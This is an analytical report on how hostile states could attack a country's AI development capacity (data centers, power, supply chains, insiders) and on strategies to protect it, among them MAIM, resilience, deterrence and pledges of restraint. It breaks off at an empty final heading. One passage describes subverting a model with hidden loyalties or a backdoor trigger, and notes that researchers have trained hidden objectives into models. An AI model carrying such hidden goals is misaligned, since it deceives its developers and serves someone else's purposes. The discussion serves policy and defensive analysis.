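# Making a Country's AI Development Harder to Attack

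## What AI development depends on and how it can be attacked

AI development capacity is the computing power, electricity, suppliers, models, data and people a country needs to build new AI systems. A few countries have most of it. Within those countries, it depends on a small number of very large data centers, a handful of chip and equipment suppliers, and a few thousand specialists. A hostile state could try to slow a rival's AI development by attacking any of these. Exposure is how much development capacity a plausible attack could remove, and for how long.

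Most published work concerns the United States, usually with China as the attacker, but the problem is not specific to those two countries. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents a symmetrical model in which two rival countries each build up chips, electricity, water, data and skilled labor while trying to degrade the other's supply.

### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Companies produce one through a training run, which takes weeks or months of computation on specialized chips. The chips process enormous quantities of text, images and code in batches, and after each batch they slightly adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who has a copy of the final weights and enough chips to run them can use the model.

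"Compute" means both the processing power of these chips and the stock of them that a firm or country holds. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes what a training system needs besides chips: fast memory beside each chip, one network inside the rack and another between racks, layers of storage for the training data, and management software that assigns the work.

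The parts of a training cluster have to run together. Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio links hundreds of thousands of chips across several buildings, and the chips exchange results continuously, so one slow machine can hold up the others, according to Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta quer fazer 1 milhão* (2026). Meta built alternative routes into the network for this reason. A training cluster is more fragile than the same number of chips processing customers' requests separately, because a network fault can idle working chips.

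The largest AI data center that the research group Epoch AI tracks is one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that it had about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in operation in November 2026. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Computing hardware therefore makes up roughly two thirds of the monetary value an attacker could destroy. The fastest projects go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data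 centers*.

Nearly all that electricity turns into heat. A rack of AI chips consumes between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and racks above 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, which older data centers cannot supply without rebuilding, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). The rebuilding can be partial. In buildings that lacked liquid cooling, Meta places modules with pumps and heat exchangers next to the racks, according to Exame. Still, a country that lost a frontier site could not simply move the work to any ordinary data center with room.

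Software, data and people are harder to count. *America's Endangered AI* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article, points out that developers everywhere build on the same free software libraries, so a flaw in a popular one can expose every organization that uses it. Clancy and Naugle note that a country can train more skilled staff, but only slowly and at high cost.

Each component depends on suppliers, many of them abroad. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) notes that most fabrication and packaging of AI chips (packaging joins processor and memory into a finished unit) happens in Taiwan, and that US data centers rely on Chinese factories for key components. These include printed circuit boards, the optical transceivers that carry data between machines, and, more recently, liquid cooling parts (American Security Project, *Securing the Stack*, 2026).

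These inputs don't substitute for one another. In Clancy and Naugle's model, a country rich in chips can keep growing only until it runs short of the electricity or water to use them. Electricity is currently the input in short supply. The American Security Project estimates that 60% of the US data center capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, and it calls limited power supply the main constraint on construction. An attack on the scarcest input therefore does more harm than an equally large attack on a plentiful one.

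### Theft, interruption and loss of capacity

An attacker may want to steal a model, interrupt an AI service, or reduce a country's capacity to develop AI. Discussions of "AI security" often fail to distinguish these goals, though they call for different defenses.

Theft takes away a developer's lead. If a spy copies the weights, the developer still has its model, chips and staff, and can start the next training run on schedule. Interruption takes a working service away from its users until the operator restores it or moves it elsewhere. Loss of capacity means that the country builds its next models later than it would have, or doesn't build them. Exposure counts only loss of capacity.

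An attack on a data center can interrupt services briefly but cause a much longer loss of computing capacity. On October 8, 2026, drones hit a data center in Russia's Ryazan region belonging to Yandex, the country's leading AI company, which had to suspend the whole site. Yandex directed its cloud customers to other zones and said that its core consumer services were unaffected, according to Reuters' *Drones Strike Yandex Data Centre in 1st Major Russian Hub Attack* (2026). Users, however, reported trouble with mail, payments and other services. The site also reportedly housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses for AI development, which had trained its language model YandexGPT, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. Yandex had not disclosed the condition of these machines. The service problems lasted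 days, but if the resulting fire destroyed the supercomputers, the lost capacity may be permanent because sanctions bar Yandex from buying comparable chips.

A government can protect one of these things in a way that harms another. The American Security Project's goal is "continuity of compute", meaning that the data centers behind federal agencies and infrastructure operators keep running through a disruption. After an attack, the quickest way to achieve that might be to move chips from training to serving users, which would keep services running but stop development. A firm could also do the reverse and cut off customers to save a training run.

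An attacker could also steal from a lab and then sabotage it. National security professionals whom Harris and Harris interviewed thought it a real possibility that China would wait until a US lab came close to superintelligence (AI far better than people at all tasks), steal what it needed to reproduce the work, and then sabotage the lab in a deniable way while Chinese firms finished the work themselves. This scenario is hypothetical, but it gives a reason to treat a theft as a possible warning of sabotage.

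### The range of attacks

**Espionage that prepares for sabotage.** A spy who maps a network to read its contents also learns how to disrupt it. The best documented case is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese government. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that China had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years so that it could disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. According to the American Security Project, the FBI identified about 200 compromised organizations, including a small-town Massachusetts utility where the group stayed in the network for ten months. AI was not the stated target, but data centers depend on these kinds of utilities.

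**Insiders.** Employees and contractors already have the access that an outsider would have to gain. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of tampering with models, rates insiders as moderately likely culprits and states as the most likely. The insider risk it describes includes junior researchers and engineers, who handle training data and weights directly and attract less notice than executives. A state can recruit or blackmail insiders, so the two categories overlap.

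A cyberattack can target development itself by corrupting the training data, the software or the training run. *AI Integrity* distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, efficient or reliable, from subversion, which gives it hidden loyalties or a backdoor (a trigger that switches on behavior the developer never intended). A subverted model still works, but it serves someone else's purposes. Sabotage delays development directly, while subversion delays it only once the developer finds out and has to retrain. The size of the danger is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that researchers have trained simple hidden objectives into models, but also that some experts expect ordinary security measures to be enough.

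**Damage to power or cooling.** Losing power distribution or cooling can disable a data center even if its servers are intact, and repairs take a long time when replacement parts are scarce, as Mint's *Decoded* explains. Hackers, saboteurs and missiles can all cause such damage.

**Interruption of supplies.** A government can forbid exports, or a war or blockade can halt them. Existing equipment keeps working, so the harm grows gradually as the victim fails to add computing capacity and then fails to replace what wears out. Russia is roughly in this position with advanced chips.

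**Influence campaigns.** A rival can also try to stop capacity from being built. The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* cites disclosures that China, Russia and Iran are working to stir up American opposition to data centers. It also acknowledges that the opposition is homegrown and that people have legitimate worries about bills, water and land. It is unknown how much delay the foreign effort adds, if any, and officials could easily misuse accusations of foreign influence against ordinary objectors.

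**Military strikes.** Drones and missiles destroy chips along with the buildings that house them. Iran hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, and Ukraine and Russia struck each other's data centers that autumn. All of these attacks took place during existing wars, and none was clearly meant to slow a rival's AI development. Even the intended target is uncertain at the Yandex site, which used to be a machine-tool factory.

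The methods differ in how easily the attacker can deny them and in how the law is likely to treat them.

| Attack | Can the attacker deny it? | Is it an act of war? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage, hidden access | Usually | No, by long custom |
| Insider sabotage | Often; it can pass for error | Rarely |
| Cyberattack on training | Often | Unsettled if nothing physical breaks |
| Damage to power or cooling | Sometimes, if by hacking or a saboteur | Possibly, if a state causes serious physical harm |
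| Interruption of supplies | Rarely; export bans are public | No for an export ban; yes for a naval blockade |
| Influence campaign | Usually | No |
| Military strike | Hardly ever | Yes |

"Act of war" is an old political phrase. The modern legal term is "armed attack", and a state that suffers one may defend itself by force under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that whether an attack qualifies depends on its scale and effects. States have not agreed whether an intrusion that ruins a billion-dollar training run but leaves every machine working would qualify.

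Attacking is less risky for a state that can deny responsibility. *AI Integrity* argues that the risk of being identified deters states, because exposure causes diplomatic damage and may bring retaliation. If so, covert attacks are the more likely threat in peacetime. Military strikes can destroy far more capacity in a day, but they are likely mostly in wars and in crises close to war. A country that prepares for only one of these threats remains vulnerable to the other.

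### Terms for protection

Hardening makes one site or system more difficult to damage or break into. For example, Ukraine has begun moving some of its digital infrastructure underground.

Dispersal spreads capacity over more places. If a firm divides 500,000 chips equally among five sites, an attack on one site removes only a fifth of them. Dispersal protects less if the sites share a dependency, meaning a supplier, power line, program or place that all of them rely on. If five data centers depend on one transmission line, an attacker can disrupt all five by cutting it.

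Redundancy is spare capacity, or a spare copy, that takes over when something is lost. A backup generator is a common example. In the strictest form, called 2N, the operator duplicates the entire system, including power, cooling and AI hardware. Fully duplicating a one-gigawatt site would cost another $44 billion, based on Epoch AI's figure for typical costs, so operators rarely have complete redundancy for chips, though they commonly keep spare copies of files.

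Resilience is the ability to keep developing AI during an attack and to recover quickly afterwards. Even a lab with no hardening is resilient if it loses a data center halfway through a training run and resumes within two weeks at another site from a saved copy of the weights.

Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. For example, if a rival's planners calculate that destroying a data center would delay its owner by only a month, they may decide that the delay is not worth a war. Deterrence by punishment relies on threats of retaliation, such as the sanctions and diplomatic consequences that *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends the United States commit to in advance. Denial works even against an attacker who doesn't fear punishment because they expect never to be identified, but the attacker must notice that the defenses are good.

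### How the question reached policy debate

Until 2025 most public argument about protecting AI concerned theft. In March of that year Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made sabotage a central concern by proposing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rival states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. In April Harris and Harris published a report, drawing on more than 100 interviews, which concluded that foreign spies had almost certainly penetrated every leading US lab. Outsiders can't easily check this claim because many of the informants are anonymous and parts of the published report are redacted. In July the White House's AI Action Plan declared data center construction a national security imperative and called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

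Clancy and Naugle remark that many of the risks were hypothetical when they began their work in January 2026; the Gulf strikes came two months later. In April, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) proposed in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States rely partly on a more resilient AI ecosystem to deter conflict. In June, the American Security Project urged Congress to make AI data centers the country's seventeenth official critical infrastructure sector. It argued that without that status, no federal agency is responsible for analyzing the risks to these data centers or leading the response to an attack.

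The standards that the Action Plan called for are still in progress. NIST's draft came out in July 2026 and was open for public comment until late September. It covers the computing environment (chips, networks, storage and software). Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a parallel effort.

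## Deciding what protection is for and how rivals will read it

A government that wants to protect its AI industry should first decide why, because different aims call for different measures. If it mainly wants to keep AI services running, protecting training is less urgent. If it wants to take away a rival's reason to attack, training must be able to continue elsewhere after a strike, and the rival must know this. If it wants one project to reach superintelligence before anyone can interfere, it will harden that project's site and say little about it.

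A rival can see a country's protective measures but not their purpose. New air defenses around a data center may mean that the owner hopes to prevent a war, or that it expects to win one. Protection could therefore make an attack less likely or more likely. Some strategists even argue that AI projects should stay vulnerable.

### The case for staying vulnerable

Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, argue that rivals would have two reasons to fear a state's attempt to build superintelligence. The state might be able to dominate every other state if it alone had superintelligence, and it might endanger everyone if it lost control of it. Rivals would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded. If every state expects this, none will dare to make the attempt.

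They think this situation already exists, because states can spy on and sabotage AI projects fairly easily, but that governments have to maintain it. They recommend that rivals tell each other which actions would bring which responses, from quiet interference with training to physical strikes. Rivals should also build data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and learn to tell a data center used to pursue superintelligence from one that only serves customers.

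In this scheme, building a fortified underground data center is both impractical and dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, so a two-year project would take six to ten years. A rival could sabotage the construction during that time, and even the finished bunker would not protect against hackers or disloyal employees. The rival could also tell from a half-built bunker roughly when its chance to strike will end, which gives it a reason to strike sooner.

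They compare this with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against each other's missiles. Each feared that an opponent with good defenses might feel safe enough to attack. States could similarly agree not to fortify their AI projects.

The argument about burial is strong, but it is about a single enormous fortress and hardly applies to saved copies of model weights, spare power equipment or training capacity at a second site. A firm can arrange some of these in weeks, and none of them creates a long, visible period when the project is both alarming and easy to attack.

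### Objections to relying on sabotage

RAND, a nonprofit research organization that often advises the US government, published the best-known critique of MAIM the same month. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat was credible or that it would keep the peace. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (February 2026) restates those objections and proposes an alternative.

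One objection is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But if a country trains its frontier models at three sites, an attacker doesn't need to hit hundreds. The objection becomes more convincing as capacity spreads, which is an argument for dispersal.

Another is that nobody would know when to attack. Progress toward superintelligence has no obvious threshold, and intelligence about a rival's labs is rarely good enough to justify starting a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) develops this point. Satellites and trade records can reveal chips and data centers, but a lab may owe its progress to better algorithms, which are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less to develop than comparable American models,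 and senior US officials of both parties said they were surprised.

A country can overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a surge toward superintelligence, or they might miss a new model design. Closer spying would reduce these errors, but it would also teach the spying country how to catch up, so the rival has good reason to treat it as theft.

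The RAND critics also point out that a state which expects to finish before its rival can act has no reason to stop. Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion, which could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They point out that military cyber units spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake, so the threat of sabotage exists whether or not anyone endorses it. They also reject RAND's description of such threats as "unilateral and coercive". They argue that pursuing total dominance is the coercive act, and that a state threatening to sabotage such a project is defending the balance of power.

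The first of these replies is persuasive, and the Volt Typhoon intrusions fit it. But it shows only that sabotage is likely, not that it keeps the peace. A country that must expect interference whatever it does has more reason to protect itself. The second reply is about who would be in the right, but a state can be in the right and still start a war by misreading its rival.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford sets out the conditions on which the scheme depends. China has to expect that American dominance would be bad for China, or at least for its ruling party, and has to threaten sabotage while racing to build its own AI. The United States has to prefer a negotiated slowdown to the risk of war. China's expectation is quite plausible, but the American preference is a less secure assumption, because American leaders might agree that a slowdown is better than war and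 still think that China is bluffing.

Formal modeling gives some support to both camps. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games between two states. The dominant equilibrium, where the players tend to settle because neither gains by changing course alone, is mutual sabotage, which is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues predict. But if the players can strike preemptively, the situation becomes less stable, as RAND's critics feared. Adding risks that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control, can make cooperation worthwhile. These results depend on the payoffs Root assumes, and nobody knows the real ones.

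### Two strategies based on resilience

Mazarr calls the alternative "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would gather enough intelligence to avoid being surprised, and would keep investing in AI so that it never fell desperately behind. The most important element is resilience. Mazarr would disperse, harden, conceal and actively defend AI infrastructure, and make society as a whole more resilient through better cybersecurity, disaster recovery, and practice at operating when systems fail.

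The strategy assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than others. Neither country would then gain mastery over the other in a single day, so neither would have a compelling moment to strike. Mazarr expects more harm from a series of separate dangers, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, and bombing a rival's data centers would prevent none of them. As evidence, Mazarr notes that neither government is acting as if a decisive moment were near, and that Chinese experts reportedly see a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model.

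This forecast about technology could be wrong. If AI began to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few months might look decisive, and the fear that MAIM describes would return. Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality here, but argues that resilience would still absorb some of the shock.

Frelinger and Mueller give similar advice but start from a different concern, artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that equals or surpasses people at a fairly wide range of tasks and can improve itself with little human help. Many people expect the first country to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and Frelinger and Mueller think this expectation is itself a danger to the United States. Their "AGI Rideout" strategy would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. It aims to avoid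 disaster on the way to AGI and leave decision-makers with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast about the strategy, Mueller compares the competition to shooting the rapids. Surviving is a large part of the task, and the government can't control the speed of the water or much of the course. Frelinger adds that time is an asset because leaders who can wait make fewer irreversible mistakes. The part of the strategy that deals with a rival's weapons may be harder to present as purely protective, since Chinese planners would see new American military capabilities whatever their purpose.

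### What the nuclear comparison supports

Both camps appeal to the Cold War, and each relies on a different half of it.

In the 1950s American and Soviet leaders feared that a surprise attack would destroy their nuclear forces before they could use them, because their bombers stood on a limited number of airfields. A leader who received a warning, perhaps a false one, had to consider launching at once, and each side knew that the other felt the same pressure. By the late 1960s both had missiles in hardened silos and in submarines at sea. Neither side could expect to destroy all of the other's missiles, so a leader could "ride out" an attack, meaning absorb it and then decide what to do. Crises became less intense because nobody had to act within minutes.

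Mutual assured destruction required weapons that were safe from attack and cities that were not. A hardened silo helped keep the peace because it guaranteed retaliation, while a shield over the cities threatened the peace because it might let its owner escape retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a fortified AI project like the shield. Mazarr treats a resilient AI industry like the silo, and argues that MAIM gets the history backwards because it makes striking first a policy, when peace had rested on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

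Mazarr is right about the history, but a protected data center keeps producing better models, while a missile in a silo doesn't make its owner stronger over time. A rival that fears the models the data center will eventually produce will not be much reassured to learn that it can't stop their development.

The shield is a poor comparison too. A missile defense would have let its owner attack without suffering retaliation, but a hardened data center leaves its owner's cities, ports and armies as exposed as before, at least until someone uses the AI to build new defenses. Hendrycks and colleagues note that states could threaten things other than AI to stop a project.

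A country that lost its data centers could still retaliate, because the forces it would use are elsewhere, whereas a country that lost its bombers in 1955 might have been disarmed. Protecting AI development therefore adds little, for now, to a nuclear power's ability to hit back, but it can reduce the attacker's gain and give the victim time. Suppose a major training run fails for no clear reason during a crisis over Taiwan. If the country can resume at another site, its leaders can spend two weeks finding out whether the cause was sabotage or a software fault. If the failure has stopped its only frontier project, they will face pressure to respond before they know.

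### Calm or alarm

International relations scholars call it a "security dilemma" when the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state feel less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is mildest when defense is easier than attack and when other states can tell the two apart. Protection for AI partly meets the second condition. A backup transformer can't be used to invade another country, but the AI it keeps running may have military uses, and a rival can't know what they will be.

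A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the same protection can calm a rival or provoke it. Suppose that planners in a rival state value each month of delay at 10 points and put the harm from the resulting war at 80. A strike on an unprotected site has an even chance of causing a 12-month delay, so the expected delay is six months, worth 60 points. That is less than 80, so they do not attack.

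Now the owner starts to build a bunker. The planners conclude that the owner is preparing for dominance, and they double the value of each month gained to 20 points. The site is still vulnerable during construction, so a strike would now gain 120 points and looks worthwhile. Once the bunker is complete, a strike would gain only one month, or 20 points, and would again not be worthwhile, so the danger is limited to the years of construction.

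If the owner had instead begun by arranging for other sites to take over, so that a strike would delay it by only a month, even the alarmed planners would expect to gain no more than 20 points. The owner could then start visible construction with much less risk. So the order of the measures matters as well as their strength. But if the planners come to believe that defeat is imminent, they may value even a month's delay at more than 80 points, and then hardly any level of protection would deter them.

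Concealment deserves special caution. Mazarr recommends both hiding parts of the AI infrastructure and being open toward China, and these aims conflict. Hidden sites are harder to attack, but they also make it harder for a rival to be sure that nothing dramatic is going on. A government can avoid some of this conflict by disclosing how much capacity it has and what that capacity is for, while keeping secret the details of layout and defense that would help an attacker.

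Direct evidence about how leaders would react is scarce. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND crisis exercises in which players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive responses. RAND has also developed a game called Breakwater to study when competitors would use cyberattacks or force to slow a rival, and how their beliefs about AI timelines affect the risks they take. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) presents results from early plays only as initial observations and hypotheses. People also take risks in a game that they might not take in office.

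Still, both the exercises and the calculation indicate that a rival's reaction depends less on the protection than on what it thinks the owner is about to gain. When officials describe data centers as the means of winning a race for permanent dominance, they make any protection of those data centers look more threatening.

### What threats of punishment add

Denial reduces what an attacker can gain, and punishment increases what it stands to lose. Suppose the owner in the example credibly threatens sanctions that the rival's planners would count as another 50 points of loss. The total loss rises to 130, which exceeds even the 120 points the rival would gain by attacking the half-built bunker. A government can make such a threat in a day, whereas construction takes years, so threats are most useful early, while protection is incomplete.

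Threats of retaliation work only if the victim can identify the attacker soon enough to respond. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports on seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which players, including former federal officials, acted as US policymakers. In the scenario, China ran an influence campaign that exploited anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The players had trouble telling protest from foreign interference, and they struggled to identify the culprit and choose a response in time. The usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses also looked like they might be too weak.

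A country therefore has to counter deniable sabotage mostly by making it hard to carry out. The threat of punishment does more against missiles and drones, but a state that launches them at a great power probably already expects a war, and an extra threat of sanctions won't change its mind.

The punishment also has to be believable. Few rivals would expect the United States to bomb a Chinese city over a corrupted training run, but they might well expect it to expel diplomats, sanction the firms involved or tighten controls on chips. Retaliating against the rival's own data centers, a tempting middle course, could start the exchange of sabotage that RAND fears.

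A government that declares its position in advance could usefully say which acts it will treat as serious. This matters most for cyberattacks that do no physical damage, because the law on them is unsettled and a rival may not know how the victim would regard one. The government can leave its exact response open to avoid a promise that its leaders might later regret. Finally, the rival must believe that it will not be punished if it holds back. A country that already faces broad controls on chip imports, and expects them to last whatever it does, has less to lose from further controls.

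### What promises of restraint can do

A promise not to attack requires little sacrifice, so on its own it is not very convincing. Mazarr concedes that the United States and China trust each other too little for pledges to solve the problem, and presents pledges as a base for further steps. The two governments have made a similar pledge before. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) cites their leaders' November 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. That modest agreement required neither side to give up anything it was known to want.

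A pledge against all sabotage would be much harder to trust than a narrower pledge against physical attacks on data centers in peacetime. Access gained for spying can also be used for sabotage, so under the broad pledge each side would keep finding intruders and suspecting them of planning sabotage. The narrower pledge would be easier to keep and to check, because everyone would see a violation. It would not cover covert interference, but it would rule out the form of attack most likely to lead to war.

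Promises to hold back AI development itself are more ambitious. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, examines when they could last. In their model, two states first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries, beyond what domestic policy already requires. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each state chooses to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that hasn't made its industry transparent can't prove that it is complying, so restraint can fail even when both sides want it. Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, but deterring a state that would cheat simply to reach AGI first requires a real chance that it will be caught.

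The prospect of punishment also fades as AGI approaches. In simplified form, a state complies as long as

$$d \times L \times n > g$$

where $d$ is the chance that the rival detects cheating, $L$ is what the cheater then loses in each later period, $n$ is the number of periods left and $g$ is the gain from cheating. With an even chance of detection, a loss of 4 per period and a gain of 10, restraint holds with ten periods left, since 20 is more than 10. It fails with four left, since 8 is less. What could still work at that stage, according to Sytsma and Moon, is a consequence that comes after AGI arrives. For example, states might agree to share certain benefits of AGI and to exclude any that had cheated.

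The two researchers recommend that governments build domestic oversight now, including registers of computing power, licenses, audits and incident reports, and that they invest in ways to prove compliance without exposing secrets. A register of computing power would also help a government plan protection, because it shows where development capacity is. The same information would be valuable to an attacker choosing targets, so the full register needs to stay confidential.

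### What to announce, and in what order

Governments can start protecting AI development before the debate about superintelligence is settled. *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (Chessen, 2026) reviews seven typical strategies for the United States, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration. Each depends on unresolved assumptions, and a government that commits too early or too late loses options. Governments therefore have reason to start with measures that would be worth having under any of the seven.

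Saved copies of models, plans for restarting elsewhere and better security against theft are fairly quick to put in place and need no conspicuous construction. They also reduce the gain from an attack before a rival has anything new to worry about. The government should decide at the same time how to describe these measures publicly. If the aim is to prevent an attack, officials should say so and stop presenting protection as part of a bid for dominance.

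Assurances come next, ahead of large building projects. The government could offer the narrow pledge against peacetime strikes, explain the program to the rival in private, and declare which attacks on AI development it would treat as serious. Visible dispersal and hardening would follow, starting with measures that protect the industry broadly. Fortifying a single frontier project comes last, if at all.

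| Measure | How a rival may read it | What to announce | What to pair with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved copies and restart plans | Ordinary insurance | That they exist and work | Nothing special |
| Spare power equipment | Ordinary insurance | The program and its purpose | Nothing special |
| Training spread over more sites | Resilience, or concealment | Total capacity and purpose | Domestic oversight that could support verification |
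| Air defense around data centers | Caution, or preparation for war | The policy, before deployment | The pledge against peacetime strikes |
| Deep burial of a frontier site | A bid for dominance | The plan, before construction | Inspection, or an agreement that neither side will do it |

These readings are judgments, and a particular rival may see things differently. Before a large program begins, intelligence analysts who know that rival should assess how its leaders are likely to interpret the program.

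Since denial depends on the attacker knowing about the defenses, a government could publish the result of a test in which a lab lost the use of one site and resumed training at another within two weeks. If the government didn't name the sites or describe the method, a rival's planners would learn how little they would gain from an attack but get hardly any help in planning one.

If Sytsma and Moon are right that verification becomes less effective as AGI appears imminent, assurances first offered during a crisis will be much less convincing than the same assurances offered years earlier. A government that expects to need them should start discussing them with its rivals while both sides still think they have time.

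## How far diversity and scale protect a country

An attack on one site does less damage to a country that has many others. The reduction depends on how evenly the country divides its capacity among them and on what the sites have in common. A government can roughly estimate both before spending anything on protection.

### Measuring concentration

Two figures are enough to start with. One is the share of capacity that the country loses if an attacker destroys its $k$ largest sites. The other is the effective number of sites:

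$$N = \frac{1}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \cdots + s_m^2}$$

where $s_1$ to $s_m$ are the shares of the country's $m$ sites. If every site is the same size, $N$ equals the real number of sites. The more unequal they are, the further it falls below that number. Competition regulators use the same sum of squares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to judge whether a few firms dominate a market.

A hypothetical country has ten sites. The largest has 30% of the compute, the next has 20%, three have 10% each and five have 4% each. The squares of these shares add up to 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.008 = 0.168, and 1 / 0.168 is about 6, so the country has about 6 effective sites. An attacker who destroys the two largest removes half the compute. If all ten sites were equal, destroying two would remove a fifth.

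The top-two share is a suitable measure when an attacker can reach only a couple of sites and picks the biggest, but it misses changes among the smaller sites. If the five small sites merged into one with 20%, losing the two largest sites would still remove half the total, but the effective number would drop from 6 to 5.

Both figures depend on what counts as a site and what counts as capacity. If the two largest sites rely on the same stretch of the electricity grid, they count as one site with half the compute in an attack on that grid, and the effective number is about 3.5. Frontier training needs many chips in close contact. If only the five sites with 10% or more of the compute can host it, the top two have 62.5% of the compute among those five, and the effective number is 4. A government should therefore do the calculation separately for sites, grid regions, owners and chip suppliers,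 and look at the worst result rather than the average.

### What the public data show

Epoch AI now tracks 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. By its latest figures, the largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts, followed by Amazon's New Carlisle site. These two have about 15% of the tracked power capacity, and the top five, all in the United States, have about 28%. The effective number of tracked sites is between 22 and 45, depending on how the remaining capacity is divided among the other 94.

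The tracked sites are only part of the picture. They hold about 46% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Smaller data centers are the most likely to be missing. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Putting these figures together, the top five sites have something like 18% of American AI compute, or between 12% and 31% given the uncertainty about coverage. That is a rough estimate, because it treats a megawatt as the same amount of compute everywhere. (New Carlisle ranks second by power but only third by computing capacity.)

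Five states have 37 of the 99 sites: Texas has 15, Ohio and Virginia seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa four each. Some of these sites are close together. Epoch AI's researchers found Amazon and Microsoft sites near Meta's Prometheus cluster in an Ohio business park. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data center only if they share an owner or operator, so the count of 99 overstates how well capacity is spread out against an attack on a local power supply.

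Ownership is more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The developers who use the chips are a different group, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance). OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Compute use among the five is about as concentrated as it would be among 4.5 developers of equal size, so no single one dominates.

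Chinese sites are much harder to count. Only three of the 86 sites in a recent version of Epoch AI's data were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of what open sources can verify. One of the better documented sites, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is roughly an eighteenth of Colossus 2, but China also has far less compute in total. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in around 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. That implies a total of some 2 million, of which Horinger would be 4%. Colossus 2 is about 5% of the American total on the estimates above, so compute could be about equally concentrated in the two countries, unless China has larger sites that outsiders haven't identified.

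China's government has also tried to spread computing across the country through its Eastern Data, Western Computing program. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 large data centers and 14 national supercomputing centers in 2023, a year after the program began. These totals cover general computing as well as AI, so they can't be used to calculate an effective number.

### What scale adds

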